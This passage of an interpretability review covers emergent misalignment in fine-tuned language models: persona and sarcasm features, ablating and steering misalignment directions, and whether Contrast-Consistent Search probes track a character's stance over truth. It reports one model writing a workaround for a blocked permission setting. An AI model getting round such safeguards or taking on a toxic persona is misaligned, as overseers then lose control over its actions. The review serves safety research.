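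Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. They also ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of on those prompts, and the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100 of 2.1 million. But this ranking relies on comparing the model with its earlier version, so it does not show that the feature would stand out in a search of a single model's activations.

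A small amount of good data reversed the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, only one ambiguous answer remained. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent. After longer retraining, the model given health data still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code, so the broad misalignment can largely disappear while some of the tendency to write insecure code remains.

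The other nine features make it harder to explain emergent misalignment as a toxic persona taking over. Six relate directly or loosely to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The other three relate to fiction or first-person narrative. The feature most associated with villainy is also not necessarily the one that most affects what a model asserts. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it state more falsehoods.

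Fine-tuning on different data also activated different mixtures of the ten features. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice did so for an understatement feature. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with a single feature.

### Do separately trained models change in the same way?

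Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a misalignment direction without using an SAE. They took the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its bad answers and on its acceptable ones, and repeated this for models trained on different harmful datasets. According to Nadaf, the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

Removing the direction also reduced misalignment across models. Soligo and colleagues found a direction at layer 24 of one model. Removing it from every layer cut the model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent, while removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90 and 78 per cent of their misalignment. Nadaf notes that all of these models were modified copies of one released model, so the agreement is between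 changes to the same starting model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds some agreement at the level of attention heads in three fine-tuned copies of a smaller Qwen model. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every copy, and activations from those heads in one copy could partly replace those in another.

The datasets in Soligo and colleagues' study, taken from earlier work, all consisted of people asking for advice and receiving bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. This shared format turns out to matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including one of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice as computer code while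 keeping its content.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

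The directions were similar when the formats matched. Changing only the format also reduced the misalignment from training by an average of 52.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tried removing the direction for insecure code from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Its misalignment rose from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30 per cent. This is strong evidence that the two directions are not interchangeable. The reason for the rise is less clear, because the published comparison does not include removing a random direction. The insecure-code direction might carry something that keeps the model's answers harmless, or removing almost any direction of similar importance might have made this model worse.

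### A persona subspace extracted in advance

A direction taken from a misaligned model could be a by-product of the training that misaligned it. Nadaf, an independent researcher, avoided this problem by extracting the persona structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligned training and keeping it unchanged in all later experiments.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then fed that answer back to it twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations must come from the description of the speaker. The usual method for finding persona vectors compares different answers, so it cannot rule out that the answers themselves caused the difference.

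Nadaf did this separately for code, medicine, finance and sport. In each domain the four leading directions of difference define a subspace, the set of all vectors that one can make by adding multiples of those four. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\cos^2(u_i, v_j)$$

where the $u_i$ are four perpendicular directions that span one subspace and the $v_j$ are four that span the other. It is 1 if the subspaces are the same and about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, if they are random, because this model's activations have 5,120 numbers. The average overlap between domains was 0.513. A reckless programmer and a reckless doctor therefore look quite similar in the model's activations. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, but the shared persona subspace lay mostly outside the shared style subspace.

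Nadaf tested whether this subspace affects emergent misalignment. Removing it from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on harmful data. As the strength increased, the rate rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent. A random vector of equal length had no effect.

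The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis (average cosine similarity 0.565), so removing it might merely have interfered with the assistant character. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the shared part, and the rate was still zero.

However, with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and its score on that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character. If so, the experiment shows that emergent misalignment requires this ability, but not that it consists of one persona. Nadaf had a test of whether the model could still portray such a character, but did not run it on the model with the subspace removed. The random control also has a weakness, because it matched the number of dimensions removed but not how much of the model's activity lay within them.

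Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36 per cent of the misalignment. This suggests that a trained model has other ways of expressing misalignment, although removal may also work less well at that stage. The type of intervention also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7B model in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. The researchers who ran it suggest that training compensated for the steering.

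Nadaf tested only one model, and its behaviour did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and the educational version. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. The contrast did appear weakly in the first step of training. Nadaf measured how far that step would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, and the shift was about 7 per cent larger for insecure code than for the educational version. But ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code on a comparable measure, so most of the early movement is unrelated to malicious intent.

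### Jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applies Wang and colleagues' method to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compares a model fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security answers with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same domain. This comparison should cancel out features that become more active simply because a model was trained on, for example, a lot of medical text.

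Of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain, most had no obvious connection with alignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, the same groups recurred in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

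Vetter and colleagues selected features that looked relevant and used them to steer the aligned models. They counted only settings that left at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
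| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment. Random features from the same top-200 lists almost never did, so the misalignment is not a general side effect of steering. As in GPT-4o, the size of a feature's rise did not predict how strongly it would steer the model.

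Different features produced different characters. Steering Gemma 2 with each of its three strongest features changed its answer to the same prompt: one answer contained fantasies of universal worship, another rigid rules for men and women, and the third rhetoric about mobilising the masses. Increasing features whose activation had fallen could reduce misalignment. In the medically trained Llama model, increasing a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. In Gemma 2, increasing a feature for polite uncertainty cut them from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. Steering away from the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reverse it.

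Vetter and colleagues also used a procedure called data attribution to investigate what kind of text such features come from. They computed the average activation of 23 misalignment features on each of a million web documents and looked at the documents that scored highest. Many described domination and coercion, or were fan-site descriptions of villains. Sarcasm features were most active on mocking blog posts about various subjects. The developers of these four models have not published the pretraining data, so the documents come from another collection of web text. They indicate the kind of writing that activates the features, but nobody has shown that the models learnt the features from it.

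Training on these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human wording, and the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. They then had a language model write new pairs based on the same documents. Training on the new pairs produced rates of up to about 10 per cent with few incoherent answers, and it also caused misalignment when the documents came from another model's feature. New pairs based on random documents had less effect. In Gemma 3, they produced a rate of 4.0 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for the selected documents.

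Both the content and the form of the documents therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already learned the villain character in pretraining, and that the harmful examples attach that character to the assistant's role. This would explain why fan pages about a villain have little effect compared with synthetic answers, which are written in the assistant's voice. The researchers could not determine whether the question-and-answer format or some property of machine-written text was responsible.

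### One persona or a bundle of features?

These findings could mean that fine-tuning switches the model from its assistant character to a malicious one, and that everything else follows from the switch. They could also mean that fine-tuning shifts many features at once, and that persona features are an important part of that shift.

Steering a single feature can make a model broadly misaligned, which seems to support the idea that the feature acts as a switch. In Gemma 3, steering with the jailbreak persona feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. But steering can push a feature much harder than fine-tuning does. The results therefore show that the feature can cause misalignment, but not how much of the misalignment from fine-tuning is due to it.

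Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further from their training data, whereas a model that had switched persona might be expected to behave badly on all subjects. They used 822 prompts from real users, each of which could plausibly receive an evil answer, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This figure overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where activations from before fine-tuning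 predicted how aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues argue that this unevenness rules out a general evil persona, because a model instructed to be evil shows no such pattern. Its average correlation across four models was only −0.08. However, that average combines −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as for the fine-tuned version, with +0.69 in Gemma. Models instructed to be evil are evidently uneven too, and in different ways. A character can also behave differently in different contexts. A persona learnt from dangerous medical advice might well appear mostly when someone asks for advice. The unevenness is evidence against a mechanism that changes every answer equally, but not against the involvement of persona features.

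The toxic persona feature rose in all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models, while Li and colleagues found directions that disagreed with one another. Both results can also hold if fine-tuning shifts a bundle of features. Suppose that it shifts only toxic persona, sarcasm and understatement, and that these three features have perpendicular directions. Medical advice shifts them by (2, 2, 1), financial advice by (2, 1, 2) and insecure code by (1, −2, 2). The toxic persona feature rises in all three cases. Each shift has length 3, so the cosine similarity is (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89, between the medical and financial shifts and (2 − 4 + 2)/9, or 0, between the medical and code shifts. Two models can therefore share a persona feature while their overall misalignment directions are at right angles. Nobody has yet checked whether this happens in the Olmo and Qwen models.

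The second reading fits the evidence better because it explains the different mixtures of features in GPT-4o, the several kinds of villain in Gemma 2, and why simply strengthening the assistant's identity worked. Nadaf's experiment is the best evidence for a common core, but that core has several dimensions, and removing it from a trained model left most of the misalignment in place.

### Persona features in current models

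Developers now use some of the same tools on their newest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features as one of several practical tools in the model's alignment assessment. OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many flags for severe misaligned behaviour as for its predecessor, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Readers can't tell from these counts which features were active when the model misbehaved.

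The most relevant results concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card, lists SAE features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion. Another part, *Section 4b*, describes an episode in which the model wrote a workaround for a blocked permission setting while features for evasion and concealment were active. These features describe what the model was doing and need not belong to any character. But the summary reports that persona vectors for perfectionist, cautious and analytical characters made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Directions for emotions such as peacefulness made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, so giving the model a more pleasant character did not necessarily make it safer.

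## When would a consistency-based search pick a character's view over the truth?

CCS uses only the activations for pairs of texts, so a persona direction can greatly change a model's behaviour without influencing the probe that CCS returns. Whether a stance feature could displace the truth direction depends on the details of the method.

### The loss, term by term

Take the question "Does the luminiferous aether exist?" as an example. CCS starts from the activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts, each centred by subtracting the average for its answer. Burns and colleagues use a linear probe to turn a centred activation $\tilde h$ into a probability that the text is true:

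$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h + \beta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the probe's list of weights and $\beta$ is a constant called the bias. Let $p^+$ be the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss, which has two terms for each pair:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+,\, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

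The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a probe could score perfectly on this term alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero, so a probe could score perfectly on it alone by calling both answers false.

| $p^+$ (aether exists) | $p^-$ (aether does not exist) | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
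|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The last two rows give opposite verdicts on the aether and have the same loss.

Burns and colleagues train the probe by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. They do this from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and check whether the result is above 0.5.

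They must also decide whether an output above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", because the loss is the same either way. In their evaluations, they tried both readings and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to decide without labels, using conjunctions (statements joined by "and"). A character with coherent opinions would presumably pass that check too, since Darwin's views about two statements constrain his view of both together.

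### Any set of verdicts has a perfect probe

Farquhar and colleagues proved that for every yes-or-no labelling of the questions, some probe reproduces the labelling and reaches the lowest possible loss (Theorem 1). The loss therefore can't be used to tell truth from any other way of sorting the questions.

The proof takes three lines. Let $g(q)$ be 1 if the labelling answers "Yes" to question $q$ and 0 if it answers "No". Define a probe by $p^+ = g(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - g(q)$. Then:

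$$\text{consistency} = \left[g - (1 - (1 - g))\right]^2 = \left[g - g\right]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min(g,\, 1 - g)^2 = 0 \quad \text{because } g \text{ is 0 or 1}$$

$$\text{averaged answer} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g + 1 - (1 - g)\right] = g$$

The proof does not depend on what the labels mean, so it applies to the true answers, to Darwin's answers, and to a rule that assigns "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

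A trained probe's loss is never exactly zero, because $\sigma$ produces only numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 therefore covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any labelling, a second probe reproduces the labelling and has the same loss as the first. Wherever the first probe's answer differs from the labelling, the second replaces each of the pair's two probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1.

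The second theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form checks for probabilities near 0 but not near 1. In the example, the original term would change from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

$$\min(p^+,\ p^-,\ 1 - p^+,\ 1 - p^-)^2$$

This gives 0.01 both before and after the swap. It also removes an accidental bias toward low probabilities. Under the original loss, a probe that had to give every text the same probability would get its lowest loss at 0.4.

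Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given labelling, and training may not find it. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that there can easily be fewer texts than dimensions, which makes linearity a weak restriction. A linear probe can then fit almost any labelling of the training questions, although one that had learnt to sort them by letter count would probably fail on new questions. A probe that had learnt a stance feature would not have this problem, because the model computes that feature for new questions too.

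The theorems therefore do not determine which of the many low-loss probes a linear search will learn. According to Farquhar and colleagues, that depends on the search's inductive biases (its tendency to find some solutions rather than others), which may vary with the prompt, the training algorithm and the model.

### A toy case with two features

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that a model's activations contain only two features. Let $t$ be +1 if the correct answer to a question is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Let $s$ be +1 if Darwin would answer "Yes" and −1 if he would answer "No". For the aether question, $t$ is −1 and $s$ is +1. The centred activations are

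$$\tilde h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v), \qquad \tilde h^- = -\tilde h^+$$

where $u$ is the truth direction and $v$ is the direction of the stance feature. They are perpendicular and have length one. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the distances between the "Yes" and "No" activations along each direction.

With a bias of zero, $p^- = \sigma(-\theta \cdot \tilde h^+) = 1 - p^+$. The two probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the consistency term is zero for all these probes, and only the confidence term can distinguish between them.

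Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, and two probes each have weights of length 4. Along the truth direction, $\theta \cdot \tilde h^+$ is 2 or −2. The smaller probability in each pair is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, and the loss is 0.119 squared, or 0.0142. Along the stance direction, $\theta \cdot \tilde h^+$ is 3 or −3, the smaller probability is 0.047, and the loss is 0.0022. The search picks the stance direction because the paired activations are further apart along it than along the truth direction, which lowers the loss. The stance direction tracks Darwin's opinions.

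A probe can also mix the two directions. Suppose half of the correct answers are "Yes", half of Darwin's answers are "Yes", and Darwin is right on 80 per cent of the questions. The best probe of length 4 then points between 7 and 8 degrees away from the stance direction, towards truth. It has a loss of 0.0019 and still gives Darwin's answer to every question. The loss has a second local minimum about 7 degrees from the truth direction, where it is about 0.0115. A run that started nearby might end there, but a researcher who kept only the lowest-loss run of several would discard it.

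These comparisons hold the length of the weights fixed, which ordinary training does not do. A probe of length 8 along the truth direction has a loss of 0.0003, lower than that of the stance probe of length 4. The larger separation gives stance an advantage at any given length, but some training runs may not end at the stance direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a cleaner result. Researchers apply it to the differences between paired activations, $\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^- = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v$, and use the sign of the top component as the answer. The differences have the covariance matrix

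$$\begin{pmatrix} a^2 & 0.6\,ab \\ 0.6\,ab & b^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

where 0.6 is the share of questions on which Darwin is right minus the share on which he is wrong. The top component is $0.46u + 0.89v$ and accounts for 84 per cent of the variance. The projection of a pair's difference onto it is $0.46t + 1.33s$, which always has the same sign as $s$.

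The search therefore scores 80 per cent overall and 0 per cent on the questions Darwin gets wrong. A researcher who checked only the overall figure would have little reason to suspect a problem, because it is higher than the 71.2 per cent that CCS averaged in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

In this noiseless example, the result depends only on whether $a$ or $b$ is larger. If $b$ fell to 0.9, the top component would give the true answer to every question, including those on which Darwin was wrong. Real activations contain noise and many more features, which would make the change more gradual.

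For the same model, the choice of questions could also determine whether the search finds the truth or a character's opinions. Burns and colleagues trained on equal numbers of questions with each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unequal numbers can harm the method. The toy case suggests one reason. If the correct answer is "Yes" for 90 per cent of questions, $t$ has an average of 0.8, which centring subtracts. The standard deviation of the truth feature then falls from $a$ to $0.6a$. If $a = 1.5$, it is 0.9, so the search would instead pick an unrelated stance feature with $b = 1$ and balanced answers.

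### Why trait directions cancel

A role vector or trait direction differs from a stance feature. Suppose the model speaks as Darwin for half the questions and as the assistant for the rest. Activations project strongly onto the Darwin role vector in the first half and weakly in the second, which can produce a lot of variance, but both texts in any one pair have the same speaker.

One can write the two activations in a pair as a shared part $m$ plus or minus half of the difference $d$:

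$$\tilde h^+ = m + \tfrac{1}{2}d, \qquad \tilde h^- = m - \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

If the role vector is equally active in both texts, it contributes only to $m$. PCA uses only $d$, so the role vector does not affect it. CCS does use $m$, but its consistency term penalises any probe that relies on $m$. For example, a probe along the role vector might give both answers to the aether question a probability of 0.88. The consistency term alone would be $(0.88 + 0.88 - 1)^2 = 0.58$, higher than the total loss of 0.25 for a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. If the model speaks as Darwin throughout, centring also removes the role vector's constant contribution before training.

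The same holds for directions such as evil and sycophancy, however much they change a model's behaviour. A stance feature does contribute to $d$, just as truth does, because it reverses between the two texts in a pair. Darwin, for example, endorses the text that affirms the aether and rejects the text that denies it.

The cancellation depends on the trait being equally active in both texts, and it might not be. When the model speaks as Darwin, "No, the aether does not exist" is out of character, and the model may represent the speaker as slightly less like Darwin after reading it. Suppose the projection onto the role vector is 5 after answers that fit his views and 3 after answers that do not. The average of 4 cancels, leaving +1 for answers that fit and −1 for answers that do not, so the role vector could work as a weak feature for Darwin's stance. The projection onto an honesty direction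 might similarly fall after a false answer, in which case the remainder would track the truth. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test with existing role vectors.

### What the loss does in a real model

The toy case is built so that the consistency term is useless. To test what each term does in practice, Schouten and Bloem trained probes on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, with 30 random starting points for each dataset. They used the symmetric loss, then removed one term at a time.

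| Dataset | Accuracy with both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Contrast-Consistent Search did nearly as well without its consistency term, but much worse without the term that Burns and colleagues added to rule out probabilities of 0.5.

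Schouten and Bloem checked whether the confidence term's only role was to rule out the uninformative solution. They ruled it out in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weights and by removing directions along which the training data did not vary. With either change or both, the consistency term alone still reached only 58 to 77 per cent.

On the IMDb reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained only for consistency were nearly orthogonal to the leading components. This is because along a direction where activations barely vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair sums to about one even if the direction represents nothing. The confidence term moves the probe towards directions with more variance, where consistency is informative.

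Schouten and Bloem conclude that a search should look for relative consistency, where the sum of the paired projections is small compared with the projections themselves. An earlier result from Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, suggests the same. They replaced the CCS loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair of activations and the displacement between them. For a certain setting, the new loss produced almost the same weights as CCS.

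If CCS mostly looks for large differences between paired activations, it should resemble PCA, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it does. In every comparison, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. On DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, PCA and a simple clustering method also performed well and varied less between runs than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from Burns and colleagues' results showing that PCA on the differences was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS.

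Some algebra shows why the methods are so similar. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the projections of the two activations onto some direction, each with an average of zero. The variance of their difference is

$$E[(z^+ - z^-)^2] = E[(z^+)^2] + E[(z^-)^2] - 2E[z^+ z^-]$$

The first two terms on the right are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the projections have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on the differences therefore favours confidence and consistency, although it was not designed to test the logic of negation.

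However, PCA and CCS do not always agree. Schouten and Bloem took activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. At the answer, PCA scored within about a percentage point of CCS on the five datasets in the table above. At the full stop, the median CCS probe scored 92 per cent on number comparisons, 98 on cities and 93 on Amazon reviews, while PCA scored 56, 51 and 53. The two methods still matched on the other two datasets.

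The consistency requirement evidently matters in those three cases, possibly because of a feature that varies a lot across the "Yes" texts and hardly at all across the "No" texts. Such a feature would produce large differences, which PCA picks out, but also large sums, which CCS penalises. CCS would not penalise a stance feature in this way, because it reverses between the two answers. The consistency term can therefore rule out some irrelevant features, but not a character's opinions.

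Relative consistency might help a little more. In the toy case it gives a tie, because the sums are zero along both directions. But suppose the pairs also share noise, with a spread of 0.1 along the truth direction and 0.3 along the stance direction. The noise is then 10 per cent of the separation for truth ($a = 1$) and 20 per cent for stance ($b = 1.5$), so the search would pick truth despite its smaller separation. Whether truth directions do have less noise relative to their separation than stance features would have to be tested.

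Schouten and Bloem restated the search as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that can be solved exactly, without a random starting point. Their versions performed about as well as CCS. They also used these versions to study datasets on which CCS was unreliable, such as SNLI, a set of sentence pairs on which CCS averaged 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. They report that such datasets do not isolate a single feature that differs between the paired texts. A dataset whose paired texts differed in both truth and a character's stance would have this problem.

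### How a feature of the prompt can get through

One experimental result seems to contradict the cancellation argument. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. A feature for the word should have cancelled, but the searches often learnt to detect it.

The word itself cancels, but the combination of the word and the answer does not. The table codes each feature as +1 or −1 and multiplies the two values to get the combination.

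| Text | Word feature | Answer feature | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No. Banana | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Yes. Shed | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| No. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The combination depends on whether the word feature and the answer feature match, so it is their exclusive or, up to a choice of sign. Its sign flips between the two texts in each pair, and it averages zero over the "Yes" texts, so centring does not remove it. A probe that uses it has a low CCS loss, and its averaged answer is "Yes" for every question with "Banana" and "No" for every question with "Shed". Theorem 1 constructs this probe when each question's label is its word.

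A linear probe can find the combination only if the model has already computed it and represents it along a separate direction, because no weighted sum of the word feature and the answer feature has the right sign in all four rows.

Commenters disputed this explanation when the researchers presented their paper online in 2023. One researcher objected that the result looked impossible, because a probe that detects "Banana" gives both texts in a pair the same probability and therefore has a high consistency loss. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe had learnt the exclusive or, and that models do represent such combinations linearly.

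The objector doubted that models store the exclusive or of every pair of features. If they did, and also stored the exclusive ors of those combinations, the number of features would grow exponentially. Linear probes should also fail whenever an irrelevant feature changes. A probe trained only on texts that end in "Banana" cannot distinguish the answer feature from its exclusive or with the final word, because the two are identical in those texts and become opposite only in texts that end in "Shed". In practice, probes often do work on somewhat different texts.

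The objector conceded the claim after testing it on LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and either did or did not contain the word "not". Linear probes classified the exclusive or of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, even though the model has no obvious use for it. They failed on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so the combination must result from training.

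The participants still disagreed about why models compute such combinations and how much they matter. The evidence suggests they are usually faint. In the LLaMA test, "not" and "Alice" appeared on the first and third principal components, while their exclusive or became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Another commenter tried a similar combination on a different model and reached at most 75 per cent accuracy. The paper's author expected ordinary features to be more salient in general. On this account, centring gives the combination a chance of being found by removing the answer feature, which would otherwise dominate.

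More centring would not solve the problem, because truth in a contrast pair also combines a property of the question (whether the correct answer is "Yes") with the answer given (whether the text ends in "Yes"). A procedure that removed every such combination would remove truth as well.

A character's stance also has this structure, and it is much more useful for predicting text than the "Banana" combination. For example, tracking whether the last sentence fits Darwin's views helps a model predict how a page of his writing continues. His stance is therefore likely to be more salient than an arbitrary exclusive or, though not necessarily more salient than truth.

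### Four meanings of "strong"

Researchers may call a persona direction strong because it is easy to read with a probe, has a large effect when used for steering, accounts for much of the variance across prompts, or widely separates paired answers. Only the separation between paired answers decides which feature a consistency-based search will favour.

A probe can read a feature accurately if the gap between its two groups is large compared with the noise, even if the gap is tiny. In the toy case, a labelled probe could read the truth perfectly with $a = 0.01$, while PCA would still return Darwin's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues found a real example when they asked T5-11B to classify texts by topic. A labelled probe solved the task, so the information was present in the activations, but it wasn't salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find, and they scored at about chance.

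The effect of steering also has no influence on these searches, which never change an activation and observe the result. Schouten and Bloem use a geometric example to explain why a probe's direction can differ from the one that steers best, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Suppose that making a statement true moves its activation along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves activations by varying amounts along (1, 1). The boundary between true and false statements must then run parallel to (1, 1), so a probe's weights must point along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the direction that changes a statement's truth value.

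A search over contrast pairs subtracts one answer's activations from the other's, so variance across prompts matters only to the extent that it remains after the subtraction. Lu and colleagues' persona components accounted for roughly a fifth to a third of the variance in ordinary replies, but that is variance across replies to different messages. Both texts in a contrast pair share the prompt and the speaker, so much of this variance would cancel. A persona could therefore account for most of the variance in a model's activations across conversations and still contribute nothing to the search.

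The size of the difference between paired answers, which the toy case calls $a$ for truth and $b$ for stance, depends on both the texts and the model. A prompt that makes the model speak as Darwin, for example, would probably increase $b$.

Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character named Alice to film-review prompts, then plotted the top three principal components of Chinchilla-70B's activations. The points grouped mainly by Alice's opinion, with smaller subgroups by whether the review was actually positive. The plots indicate that her opinion was the more salient feature on those prompts, but they do not show by how much, because the paper does not report the variance for either feature.

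Researchers could estimate $a$ and $b$ from contrast pairs labelled for both truth and the character's view, including enough questions on which the two disagree. A linear regression of the activation differences on both sets of labels would give one vector for truth, whose length estimates $a$, and one for the character's view, whose length estimates $b$.

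## Have consistency-based searches been seen to follow a character or a stance?

In several experiments, searches for truth have instead returned a character's opinion or a political leaning. The effect is clearest when the prompt states the opinion outright, and there is less evidence for it when the model has to infer the opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments at Google DeepMind in 2023. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a copy of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Each experiment compared an ordinary prompt with an altered one. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and reported every probe's accuracy, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues also ran PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters.

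### Random words and a stated opinion

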